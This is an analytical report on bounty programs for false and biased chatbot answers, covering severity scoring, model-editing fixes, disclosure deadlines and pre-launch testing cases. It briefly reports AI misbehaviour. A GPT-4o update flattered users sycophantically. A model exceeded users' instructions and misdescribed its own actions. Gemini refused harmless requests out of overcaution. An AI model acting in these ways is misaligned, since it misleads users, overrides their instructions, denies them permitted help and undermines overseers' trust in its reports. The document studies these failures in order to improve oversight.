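Hospitals use the NCC MERP index to classify medication errors by harm. Its nine categories range from circumstances that could lead to an error, through errors that never reached a patient, to errors that may have contributed to a death. Hospitals can classify errors this way because they know what happened to the patient. Nobody has yet relied on a chatbot's answers before its launch, so the reviewer has to predict what would happen if someone believed them. Fact-checkers make a similar prediction when they choose which rumours to investigate, and commonly consider how far a claim might spread and what people might do if they believed it.

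Such predictions vary a great deal between people. In a user study for *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers anticipate harm from AI applications, participants listed 895 different harms. Three raters from a group of seven judged each harm, scoring how far they agreed that it was severe and that it was likely. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, barely better than chance. If a bounty program based rewards on such ratings, a reporter's reward would depend mostly on who rated the report.

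Raters may agree more often if they answer more specific questions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used AIVSS, which extends CVSS to AI, to assess security threats to a system through which AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight people rated threats on the 11 CVSS inputs and ten more about AI agents. A formula worked out the severity band from their answers, so they never chose one themselves. Two raters' answers led to the same band 92 per cent of the time.

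That raw percentage would be less impressive if most of the threats belonged in one band. Threats to a payment system are also easier to define than the social harms in *Farsight*. Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't guarantee agreement, since Wunder and colleagues' participants disagreed even about the simple question of whether a victim had to do anything. But a reviewer can discuss "could this dose injure someone?" with a pharmacist more easily than "how severe is this?"

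Bugcrowd uses a severity scale for bias in private tests that customers commission. Testers earn more for more severe findings. The customer decides how to score severity, with Bugcrowd's advice, so the organisation that pays the rewards also controls the scale that sets them. Publishing the scale before testing starts would limit the customer's temptation to mark findings down.

### An illustrative scale for false answers

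A scale for factual failures could multiply four numbers:

severity score = consequence if believed × times asked a month × failure rate × chance that the user does not notice

The last three numbers together give the number of people who would believe the false answer each month. In this illustration, the consequence for each of those people is scored as 1 point for a nuisance, 100 for a serious loss of money, work or reputation, and 1,000 for a serious injury or death. Every figure in the table is invented.

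| Failure | Consequence | Asked a month | Failure rate | Not noticed | People who believe it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 40 | 40,000 |
| Invented court case | 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 200 | 20,000 |
| Wrong date in trivia | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2% | 95% | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| False claim that a living person committed fraud | 100 | 200 | 50% | 90% | 90 | 9,000 |

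The invented court case scores fairly low for such a frequent fault because most lawyers in this example check their citations. The wrong dose ranks first even though it misleads the fewest people.

Now suppose the developer decides that a serious injury is worth 400 points instead of 1,000. The score for the wrong dose falls to 16,000 and the order changes:

| Rank | Injury worth 1,000 points | Injury worth 400 points |
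|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong drug dose (40,000) | Invented court case (20,000) |
| 2 | Invented court case (20,000) | Wrong date in trivia (19,000) |
| 3 | Wrong date in trivia (19,000) | Wrong drug dose (16,000) |
| 4 | False claim about a person (9,000) | False claim about a person (9,000) |

An answer that gives a dangerous dose now ranks below a trivia mistake, although the chatbot has not changed. Nobody can calculate how many nuisances equal one injury, so the developer has to choose a weight and defend it.

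The other inputs are uncertain too. A reporter can measure the failure rate by sampling answers, but only the developer knows how often people ask a question, and before launch it has to estimate this from an earlier model or a similar product. The chance that users notice an error is even harder to estimate, though the developer could show the answer to a few dozen typical users and ask whether they would check it. If each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of two, the score could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction. A score twice that of the invented court case is therefore very weak evidence that a failure is more severe.

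Broad bands would reflect this better than exact scores. Suppose scores below 1,000 are low, those from 1,000 medium, from 10,000 high and from 100,000 critical. The false accusation would then be medium and the other three high. The developer still needs to publish the four inputs so that a reporter can challenge a particular estimate.

The accusation shows another weakness in the formula. The people who believe it may suffer no harm, while the person it names could lose a job because one employer asked the chatbot about them. Counting believers works for advice, where each of them runs a risk, but it poorly measures harm to someone who never used the product.

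### Severe harm to few people

The chatbot might get the dose of a drug for a rare disease wrong as often as in the first example, but people ask about the drug only ten times a month. On average, 0.4 people a month would believe the wrong answer, which gives a score of 400 and a low rating. Over a year, about five people would believe a dangerous dose was correct, but the developer would still give the trivia mistake priority.

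The developer could prevent this by rating any failure that might realistically cause death or serious injury as at least high, however few people ask the question. It could also cap nuisances at low, however many people see them. Both drug errors would then be high and the trivia mistake low, whether an injury counted for 1,000 points or 400. The developer would be relying on a judgement that most people would share, instead of having to decide exactly how many nuisances equal one injury.

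The minimum gives reporters a reason to invent dramatic consequences, since almost any medical error could kill somebody in some circumstances. FIRST tells CVSS reviewers to consider only reasonable outcomes that an attacker could confidently achieve. A bounty program could similarly require reporters to describe a plausible series of steps from the answer to the injury, and have a specialist check it. Reporters should also have to show that the error recurs, so that a one-off answer doesn't qualify.

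It could also become expensive. There are thousands of rarely used drugs, and if the chatbot is wrong about many of them, people could file a separate high-severity report for each. Grouping reports that probably share a fix would limit the cost. If too many failures were still rated high, the developer could rank those failures by score.

This minimum would not help with many of the biases that worried AJL, because they cause neither death nor injury. For those, the developer could measure the share of a group affected instead of the total number of people. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 5,000 belong to a small minority. One bias affects half of that minority, or 2,500 people, and an equally severe one affects 2 per cent of all users, or 20,000 people. The bias against the minority ranks lower by total but far higher by share. A developer could rate each bias both ways and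 use the higher rating.

Like Twitter's rubric, the automatic test for bias in loan predictions can overlook errors that affect small groups. In the earlier example, the bank accepted only improvements that cut its overall error rate by at least 0.4 percentage points. An improvement for a group that makes up 0.3 per cent of borrowers could never qualify, even if the model had been wrong about every one of them. The bank would need a lower threshold for small groups, and enough past cases from each group to tell a real improvement from chance.

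Bias against small minorities is easier to test in chatbots, because a reporter can write 200 paired prompts about a group without finding 200 of its members. Reviewers would still need fresh prompts to rule out groups whose results looked bad by chance. The developer would also have to decide which groups qualify. It could start with those that discrimination law protects, then let reporters argue for others.

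## Correcting and disclosing accepted failures

A high severity rating gives a failure priority, but engineers still have to decide what to change. Suppose a developer accepts a pharmacist's report that its chatbot often tells users they can take ibuprofen with lithium. The possible corrections differ in how many related questions they affect and what else they might break.

| Correction | What it reaches | What it may break |
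|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Potentially every question that depends on the same knowledge | Answers on other subjects |
| Edit the stored fact | The original question and sometimes related ones | Earlier edits and general abilities |
| Look up a database | Questions the software recognises as being about drug interactions | Answers on which the database is wrong or out of date |
| Filter the answers | Wordings that the filter catches | Correct answers that resemble the false one |
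| Refuse the topic | Questions the software recognises as being on the topic | Correct answers that people needed |
| Change the model card | People who read the card | Nothing in the model, but the developer now promises less |

Retraining can correct the widest range of answers, because a model may apply what it learns from new examples to questions the examples don't cover. It can also overgeneralize. If the examples warn people on lithium against ibuprofen and naproxen, the model might also warn them against paracetamol, which they can normally take. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes retraining as prohibitively expensive for keeping a model's knowledge current. A developer would therefore probably collect reports and correct the errors together in the model's next version, and patients would keep getting the wrong answer until its release.

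Model editing, in which engineers change a small share of the weights to replace one stored fact, takes less computation. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets three tests for such a correction. The chatbot should give the new answer to the original question. It should also correctly answer rewordings of that question and other questions that depend on the fact, such as which painkiller someone on lithium should buy. Its answers to unrelated questions should not change.

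Edits often fail the second test. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports a consensus among researchers that edits carry over to other questions extremely poorly. In its own experiments, some edits did carry over when the researchers applied standard methods to the latest models and used those models as ordinary chatbots. But many different versions of a model can fit the same edit, and researchers don't understand well why a method produces one version rather than another. A developer therefore can't assume that correcting a model's answer about ibuprofen will also correct its answer about naproxen.

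Some model edits appear successful only because the model has learned a shortcut instead of the correct fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* found that standard tests neglect negative cases, so they don't detect these shortcuts. For example, a chatbot that learned to answer "no" to every question that mentioned ibuprofen would pass a test that only asked about dangerous combinations, but fail when asked about a safe one.

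A successful bounty would also produce a long series of edits. *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier findings that models may forget previous edits as new ones accumulate, and that editing can harm reasoning and question answering. This happens partly because training a model to prefer one answer does nothing to preserve the probabilities of the others. KLOD, an editing method, tries to keep those probabilities close to their original values.

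A database lookup does not change the model's weights. Software finds the relevant entry and adds it to the prompt, so the developer can correct or remove the entry at any time. The lookup fails if the software does not recognise Advil as a brand of ibuprofen, or if the model does not use the entry. A filter that blocks answers approving the combination when they contain "ibuprofen" and "lithium" would also miss answers that say "Advil". Filtering for "lithium" alone would interfere with questions about batteries.

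The bluntest correction is to make the model refuse the whole topic. After Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the company removed the label. This stopped the insult, but the app could no longer identify real gorillas. If a chatbot gets 5 per cent of interaction questions wrong, refusing them all withholds 95 correct answers for every five false ones. That may be right for drug doses but would be absurd for film dates. A warning on the model card, like the one added at DEF CON, doesn't change any of the model's answers. For the lithium error, a temporary filter followed by a database lookup seems most sensible, because both can be added before the next model is ready.

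### Testing whether the correction holds

Rerunning the reporter's prompts is a poor test of a correction, because engineers may have used those prompts to make it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose adding reported examples to both the developer's training data and its test data. No example should go into both, or the model may pass because it has learned the answers. If the pharmacist supplied 1,000 drug pairs and the reviewer used 200 to check the report, the remaining 800 are enough for four retests, each with 200 fresh pairs.

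If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1.5 per cent, it still has about a 5 per cent chance of answering all 200 retest questions correctly (0.985²⁰⁰). After a perfect retest, the developer can therefore say that the rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, but not that it has eliminated the error.

The developer also needs to check whether the correction made other answers worse. Suppose it asks 500 questions about other medicines before and after the correction, and 12 answers change from right to wrong while three change from wrong to right. If the correction had no overall effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. For a bias failure, the developer can also use new paired prompts to check whether the model now favours the other group.

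A new version of a model can bring back an old failure, just as newer versions of ChatGPT mishandled some medical questions that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence for each accepted report and periodically retesting later versions. They note that users often can't tell which version they are using and can't reproduce a fault after it is fixed, so the stored record may be the only proof that the fault existed.

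Some corrected failures will also appear to return purely by chance, so the developer should draw a second sample before reopening a report.

### Why security researchers set deadlines

Project Zero is a Google team that searches for security faults in widely used software. For more than a decade, its researchers had let developers decide when to publish details of faults. Many repairs took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). The team therefore gave developers 90 days to repair each fault, then published the details of any that remained unrepaired.

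Of 1,927 faults reported between February 2015 and July 2025, developers repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a repair. Developers repaired four fifths of the faults that missed the first deadline before the second, which suggests that they timed their work to meet the deadlines. The team also says that one developer's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years, although other changes during that time may have contributed.

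Project Zero tightened its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not the developer has repaired the fault. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Previously, a developer that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the update. Silvanovich considers that extra time pointless now that attackers can use AI to work out a fault from its repair almost immediately. AI also makes it more likely that attackers will find the same fault independently.

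Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason for cutting the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for severe faults and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The policy allows more time when a developer cannot repair a fault quickly, for example because the repair requires a change to a technical standard.

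Developers told Project Zero that deadlines can distort priorities, since engineers may fix a minor fault that has a deadline before a severe one that doesn't. They also warned that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages partly for that reason.

### How a deadline changes a developer's speed

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets the deadline for disclosing a vulnerability and a developer that chooses when to release a repair. Without a deadline, the developer usually takes longer than is best for society. A shorter deadline makes the developer work faster, and sometimes the developer releases the repair exactly when the deadline expires.

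A simplified version, with invented figures, shows why. Let *t* be the day of the repair and *D* the deadline. The developer's cost is

C = A/t + b·t + r × max(0, t − D)

The first term is the cost of working quickly, which rises as *t* falls. The developer loses *b* for each day the fault remains and another *r* for each day after publication. Suppose *A* is 1,000,000, *b* is $100 and *r* is $300. With no deadline, the cheapest day to finish is √(*A*/*b*), or day 100. After publication the daily loss is $400, so the developer would prefer to finish by √(*A*/400), or day 50.

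| Deadline | Developer finishes |
|---|---|
| None | Day 100 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Day 30 | Day 50, 20 days late |

If the fault costs society as a whole $1,000 a day, the best time for society to have it fixed is about day 32. The developer takes longer because most of that loss falls on other people. A deadline helps, but in this example a deadline shorter than 50 days makes the developer no faster than a 50-day one.

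Arora and colleagues also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better repair. If some users can protect themselves without a repair, the public body can set a shorter deadline, but those users' precautions can leave others worse off.

### When no attacker is waiting

When a chatbot is wrong about lithium, publishing the failure lets patients who hear the warning check the label or ask a pharmacist. Secrecy can protect users from attackers, but it doesn't help a patient who doesn't know the chatbot is wrong. In the severity example, 40 people a month believed a dangerous dose, so keeping that failure secret for 90 days would leave about 120 people uninformed.

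The argument for putting pressure on the developer still applies, and may be stronger, because retraining can take months and no criminal is forcing the company to hurry. The developer still needs time to check that the report is right, because a false alarm about a medicine could lead patients to distrust correct advice.

Attackers can exploit a few kinds of factual failure. If a chatbot keeps recommending a software package that does not exist, a criminal can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. The deadlines used for security bugs suit this case. If a chatbot invents an accusation against a living person, repeating it in a public notice would spread it, so the notice should describe the failure without naming the victim.

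For most other errors, the developer could publish a warning soon after accepting the report and the full evidence later. Willis (2025) describes a Project Zero trial in which the team announced a fault within about a week of reporting it, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. A chatbot's developer could similarly announce that it had confirmed errors about lithium interactions, then publish the prompts 30 days later. The announcement would lead journalists to ask the chatbot about lithium, but it would also let patients know to be careful. If the model has not launched yet, the launch date is the deadline.

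Project Zero has also stopped making publication depend on whether a fault counts as repaired, because it often had to contact a developer several times to settle the question. This policy would suit false answers even better, because a correction may only reduce the failure rate, for example from 12 per cent to 2 per cent. The developer could publish both figures without having to call the failure fixed.

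### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues wanted a disclosure process for models that everyone expects to make some mistakes. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which the developer has to publish in an extended model card. The intent covers the system's purpose, with precise performance figures where possible, and the scope lists limitations, including problems that the developer can't or won't resolve within a year.

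The reporter submits prompts and answers, and explains how the answers contradict the card. The developer checks the evidence, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It may reject a report because the sample was biased, or ask for more data. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel.

The panel matters most when only the developer can see the evidence. Suppose a company rejects the lithium report because its private records show a failure rate of 2 per cent. The panel could examine those records without giving them to the pharmacist. If the records didn't refute the report, the panel could accept the flaw over the company's objection, and the company would have to start work on it.

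Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid reports by promising less. If the share of people using a chatbot for some purpose passes a set threshold, that purpose comes within scope even if the card never mentioned it. The developer of a chatbot that millions of people consult about medicines would then be responsible for its mistakes about them. However, the developer holds the usage records, so someone outside the company would need to check the share. The exclusion for problems that will take more than a year to fix also favors developers, since it could cover nearly every error that needs retraining.

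Cattell acknowledged in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the proposal left out its drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it. Parts of it were then tried at the 2024 DEF CON event. People responsible for OLMo's safety made the decisions, and helpers raised participants' cases with them, so the trial is little evidence of how a company would respond to a panel that could overrule it.

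### One failure in three chatbots

Chatbots trained on similar text may share a failure. Ruth Appel, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, calls such flaws "transferable". A pharmacist who notices one has to find and fill in a separate report form for each developer, and may give up after the first.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to address five problems they found in existing systems. Besides having the obscure channels and incomplete forms already described, these systems accept different kinds of fault and classify them differently. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same fault could affect the competitors' models. Few systems explain how to handle material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child abuse, though this will seldom matter for a factual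 failure.

Suppose the pharmacist asks three chatbots the same 200 questions about drug interactions and reports a flaw through FLARE-AI. The pharmacist must first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child abuse material. The answer to all three is no, so the system treats the report as a hazard, meaning a condition that may lead to harm, and skips the questions about attackers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a longer version has up to 30.

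The pharmacist names the three models and attaches the evidence. FLARE-AI turns this into a standard machine-readable file, suggests recipients and sends the file to those the pharmacist selects. FLARE-AI stores nothing by default, and the pharmacist can download the report without sending it to anyone. The developers' responses could still differ, as in this invented example.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers out of 200 | What the model card says | Likely response |
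|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | At most 5% wrong | Accept |
| B | 14 | At most 5% wrong | Ask for a larger sample |
| C | 24 | Not for medical advice | Reject as out of scope |

Chatbot B's result would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time if its card were accurate. Chatbot C is as bad as A, but the pharmacist would need something like the common-use clause to get the report accepted. FLARE-AI delivers all three reports and leaves the decisions to the developers.

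If developer A publishes its correction after 30 days, anyone can try the same questions on B and C. That is useful for patients, but it gives B and C less time than they may have expected. A single publication date would be fairer, and Stanford HAI describes a proposed coordination centre that could arrange one. If A passes the report to B before the pharmacist does, B might treat the pharmacist's copy as a duplicate and not pay for it. Bounties that share reports should credit the first person to report the failure to any of the developers.

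Longpre and colleagues improved the FLARE-AI form using comments from security researchers who had reported real flaws through early versions. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster corrections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, so somebody is more likely to read the reports it sends.

### Who controls the findings

A developer that runs its own bounty decides whether a report is valid, how severe the failure is, what to pay and when to publish, and it has a financial interest in each decision. For example, a company preparing to sell a chatbot to hospitals would save money and avoid embarrassment by rating an error about lithium as minor.

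Secrecy terms make such decisions hard to check. Kucenko and colleagues found that two of the five bias bounties, Twitter's and Bias Buccaneers', let participants publish after a set time, but could not establish the rules of the other three. OpenAI asks people who report security flaws to keep the details private until it has a fix or an adequate safeguard, and then agrees on a publication date with them. If a bounty for false answers copied this rule, a failure could stay secret indefinitely, because it may never be completely fixed. Setting a fixed publication date avoids this, and so does publishing the details if a developer declines to fix a flaw, as Project Zero has done.

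Reporters also need a safe harbour. Asking a chatbot about ibuprofen is ordinary use, but using software to send it 1,000 questions may break its terms of service, and paired prompts about race may be flagged as abuse by an automatic filter. A useful safe harbour would cover both kinds of testing and protect reporters from losing their accounts as well as from being sued. It would bind only the company that offered it, so someone testing chatbots from several companies would need one from each.

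Outside researchers who investigate flaws in AI models still have only patchy protection. In 2024 US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI, partly because the main obstacle was companies' control over accounts, which copyright law does not govern. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called on developers to protect outside researchers who investigate flaws of every kind. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbour essential and researchers' liability a difficult question.

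An independent bounty would remove some of the developer's control. Nathaniel Dennler and colleagues held a workshop where queer participants criticised and redesigned bias bounties. The participants questioned who owned the bounties, whom the incentives served and whether the bounties worked, and the researchers concluded in 2023 that communities should own them. People affected by a bias could then decide what counts as harm, which would answer the objection that Twitter's rubric undervalued harm to trans people.

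If a bounty run independently of the developer accepted 100 reports a year, paid $600 for each and spent $350 checking each one, it would need $95,000 a year before paying any staff. It could not make the developer correct anything, or test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Its organisers would lack the usage records needed to estimate how many people a failure affects. Companies could fund it, but they might withdraw the money after an embarrassing finding unless they had committed several years of funding in advance.

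As a compromise, the developer could provide the money and access while an outside body judges the reports and publishes the results on a fixed date. The developer would keep control of repairs, which it alone can make. This would probably satisfy most pharmacists, though perhaps not a community that objects to the product itself.

### False statements about people

A report that a chatbot has defamed someone may have legal consequences, because it can be evidence that the developer knew about the defamatory statement. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet*, an English court held in 1999 that an internet provider could not claim to be an innocent distributor of a defamatory post after the victim had asked it to remove the post. The comparison is inexact because a user wrote that post, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies the system that produced the words.

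In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which counted against his claim for punitive damages.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, saying its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and had continued to do so after he complained in August 2024. Meta settled in August 2025, so the court never decided whether his complaint had made the company liable.

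A developer should treat a bounty report of a false statement about a person as possible legal notice, especially if that person submitted it. It should send the report straight to its lawyers and block the statement while they investigate. The legal risk could tempt it to exclude such reports so that it can say it never knew, but that would be a worse response.

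## Running the bounty before launch

A developer that learns of a failure before launch can correct it before any customer relies on the answer. The public mistakes of recent years give a rough idea of whether outside experts would find such failures in time. This evidence is slightly biased in the experts' favor, because it is easier to think of the right question after seeing the wrong answer. Most of the examples also come from Google, whose mistakes attract a lot of attention.

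### Two mistaken advertisements

On 6 February 2023 Google posted a Twitter advertisement for Bard, its new chatbot. The advertisement showed a user asking which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. According to Quartz, the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay spotted the error, and Reuters and New Scientist then reported it.

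On 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Coulter and Bensinger (2023), in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, blamed both the error and a Google event that day that failed to impress investors. Google responded that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we’re kicking off this week with our Trusted Tester program", so outside testing began in the same week as the advertising.

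Google made a similar mistake two years later in a Super Bowl commercial. BBC's *Google remakes Super Bowl ad after AI cheese gaffe* describes how Gemini, Bard's successor, told a Wisconsin cheesemonger that Gouda accounted for "50 to 60 percent of global cheese consumption". A blogger pointed out on X that this was false. Entrepreneur's *Google Re-Edited Its AI-Generated Super Bowl Ad* (2025) quotes the reply of a Google executive, who defended the figure on the grounds that several websites gave it. Google removed the figure from the advertisement before the game. The cheesemonger told WPR, the state's public radio network, that he had asked for the change.

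An astronomer who read the Bard advertisement would probably have caught the error. A bounty might have missed it, because Bard could have answered the same question correctly for everyone who tested it. A bounty's reviewers would have had difficulty judging the Gouda figure, because they would have found several websites that gave the same figure. They would have needed someone who knew the dairy trade, or a source that had not copied the others. An advertisement contains only a few fixed answers, so it is simplest to pay a specialist to check them before publication.

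### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let Gemini generate pictures of people. About three weeks later, its pictures went viral because they inaccurately showed people of various ethnicities in historical scenes and often left out White people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google paused the feature that Thursday and published an explanation the next day.

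In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes of the errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

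Historians with a few days' access would almost certainly have found the first problem, since it affected a whole class of ordinary requests. Paired prompts that differed only in the ethnicity requested could have exposed any refusals that depended on ethnicity. Raghavan did not say whether anyone at Google had noticed either problem before launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" in a note reviewed by NPR (Michigan Public, 2024). His promise suggests the existing checks were inadequate, but it does not show whether they missed the failure or someone overlooked a warning.

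### Advice to eat rocks

In May 2024 Google brought AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days, users of X, Threads and Bluesky were sharing absurd answers. Fortune (2024) quoted one that recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reported another that counted only 17 white American presidents, and its author reproduced an answer that advised eating one to three rocks a day.

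According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, the company had tested the feature with red-teaming, samples of typical questions and a trial on a share of real searches. But before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages discussed the question. A satirical article did, and a supplier of geological software had republished it, so the summary repeated the joke as advice. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

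A geologist invited to test AI Overviews would have asked about minerals, but probably never about eating them. A misinformation expert might have suggested the wider category of questions that only satirists and jokers have answered. A similar idea, using invented laws, won a prize at DEF CON a few months later. The false count of presidents was much easier to find, and a historian or a simple automated test could have caught it.

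Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing summaries for some searches. It also complained that many of the screenshots were fakes, including some that appeared to recommend leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant. A bounty could not have prevented the fakes, because the AI never gave those answers.

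In the same post, Google called its protections for health questions strong and said it had added more. A Guardian investigation in January 2026 found that they still had gaps. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. The AI summaries also gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Google removed the summaries for two questions about normal ranges, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that the removal applied only to specific phrases.

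This is the strongest argument for paying experts. A liver specialist would know that a single range can mislead patients, while most patients would have no reason to doubt the range. A report covering many wordings would also have shown Google whether removing two phrases was enough. But a bounty that ended with the 2024 launch might not have helped, because Google could have introduced the error in the 20 months that followed.

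### When testers object and the company launches anyway

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an unusually full account of how the update got through its checks, though this was not strictly a factual or bias failure.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. However, the results looked good in its standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' impressions, although it had no test for excessive agreeableness. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began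 returning users to the old version on Monday.

A bounty that accepts only systematic flaws would have rejected these testers' reports too, because they described a feeling that something was off and gave no failure rate. The developer could set aside some reviewer time to turn such impressions into tests. If three testers independently say that a model is too agreeable, a reviewer can write 200 questions in which the user is wrong and count how often the model agrees.

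OpenAI said it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly. In September 2026 it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for such reasons. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the model, due in October, had gone beyond users' instructions and failed to describe its own actions accurately. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, stressed the model did not seem to have gone rogue and had mostly just made mistakes.

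A false account of what a model has done is close to a factual failure, so OpenAI has shown that it will give up a launch over something other than a catastrophic risk. It is less clear that a company would do so because a pharmacist had found errors about lithium, since those errors affect only one subject, which the company could restrict instead.

### Who gets early access now

Outsiders already test some models before launch, but usually as contractors or volunteers. OpenAI's 2025 account describes red-teaming by staff and outsiders for its most advanced models and for risky new products. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models early and give feedback. Rethink Priorities notes that OpenAI paid invited experts a salary to look for bad behaviour in GPT-4 before its release.

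OpenAI's biology bounty shows how a developer can run an invited programme. It tests safeguards against dangerous biological information, so only its format is relevant to a bounty for false answers.

| Round | Applications | Testing | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Until 27 July 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
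| GPT-5.6 onwards | Continuous since July 2026 | Continuous | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) limited the first round to people it had invited or approved. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept those terms. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme, and applicants to the GPT-5.5 round did not have to apply again.

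The first round began more than five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so it was not a pre-launch test. OpenAI's announcements of the later rounds do not offer access to unreleased models either. None of these programmes paid for false answers, and the GPT-4 testers earned a salary for a broader search, so the programmes are precedents for only parts of a pre-launch factual bounty.

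*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, argues that developers should start rewarding reports of hallucinations once their internal tests stop finding new ones. This would avoid paying outsiders for errors the company could find itself. But the tests may stop finding errors because no one on staff knows what to ask, and in medicine that could happen long before the errors become rare. Giving a few specialists early access would show whether the tests had missed many errors.

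### Leaks and moving targets

Every additional tester increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing something during the programme, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 21 per cent with 24 testers and 87 per cent with 200. The developer can reduce the damage by hiding the model's name and launch date, and by giving access only through a page that records each tester's conversations. Testers checking drug advice, for example, don't need to know what else the model can do.

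A permanent non-disclosure agreement like OpenAI's would be a poor choice for false answers, because it would stop experts from warning patients after launch. The agreement could instead expire at launch for failures the developer hasn't corrected, and 30 days later for the rest. Experts whose reports the developer rejected should also be free to publish after launch, because otherwise the developer could silence critics by inviting them to take part and then rejecting their reports.

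The model may also change during testing, because engineers often keep improving it until shortly before launch. An expert may spend a week documenting an error that the engineers have already fixed, or approve an answer that a later change breaks. The developer can let experts test a frozen copy while engineers keep working on another. It should pay for any valid failure in the frozen copy, since the experts cannot control what the engineers change, and then check whether the failure remains in the version it plans to launch.

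Short release cycles make it harder to run a bounty before launch. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported on 18 November that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. A bounty report on Argon could therefore have been out of date for the app's users before reviewers finished with it.

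Teams can work on several models at once, so the pace of releases does not show how long each model was available inside the company before launch. Not every release needs a full round of expert testing, but similar overall scores are a weak reason to skip it. Neon scored one point higher than its immediate predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index, and such a small difference does not show whether an old error in drug advice has returned. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, that no launch is really small, from its experience with GPT-4o, which had received five major updates under the same name in about a year.

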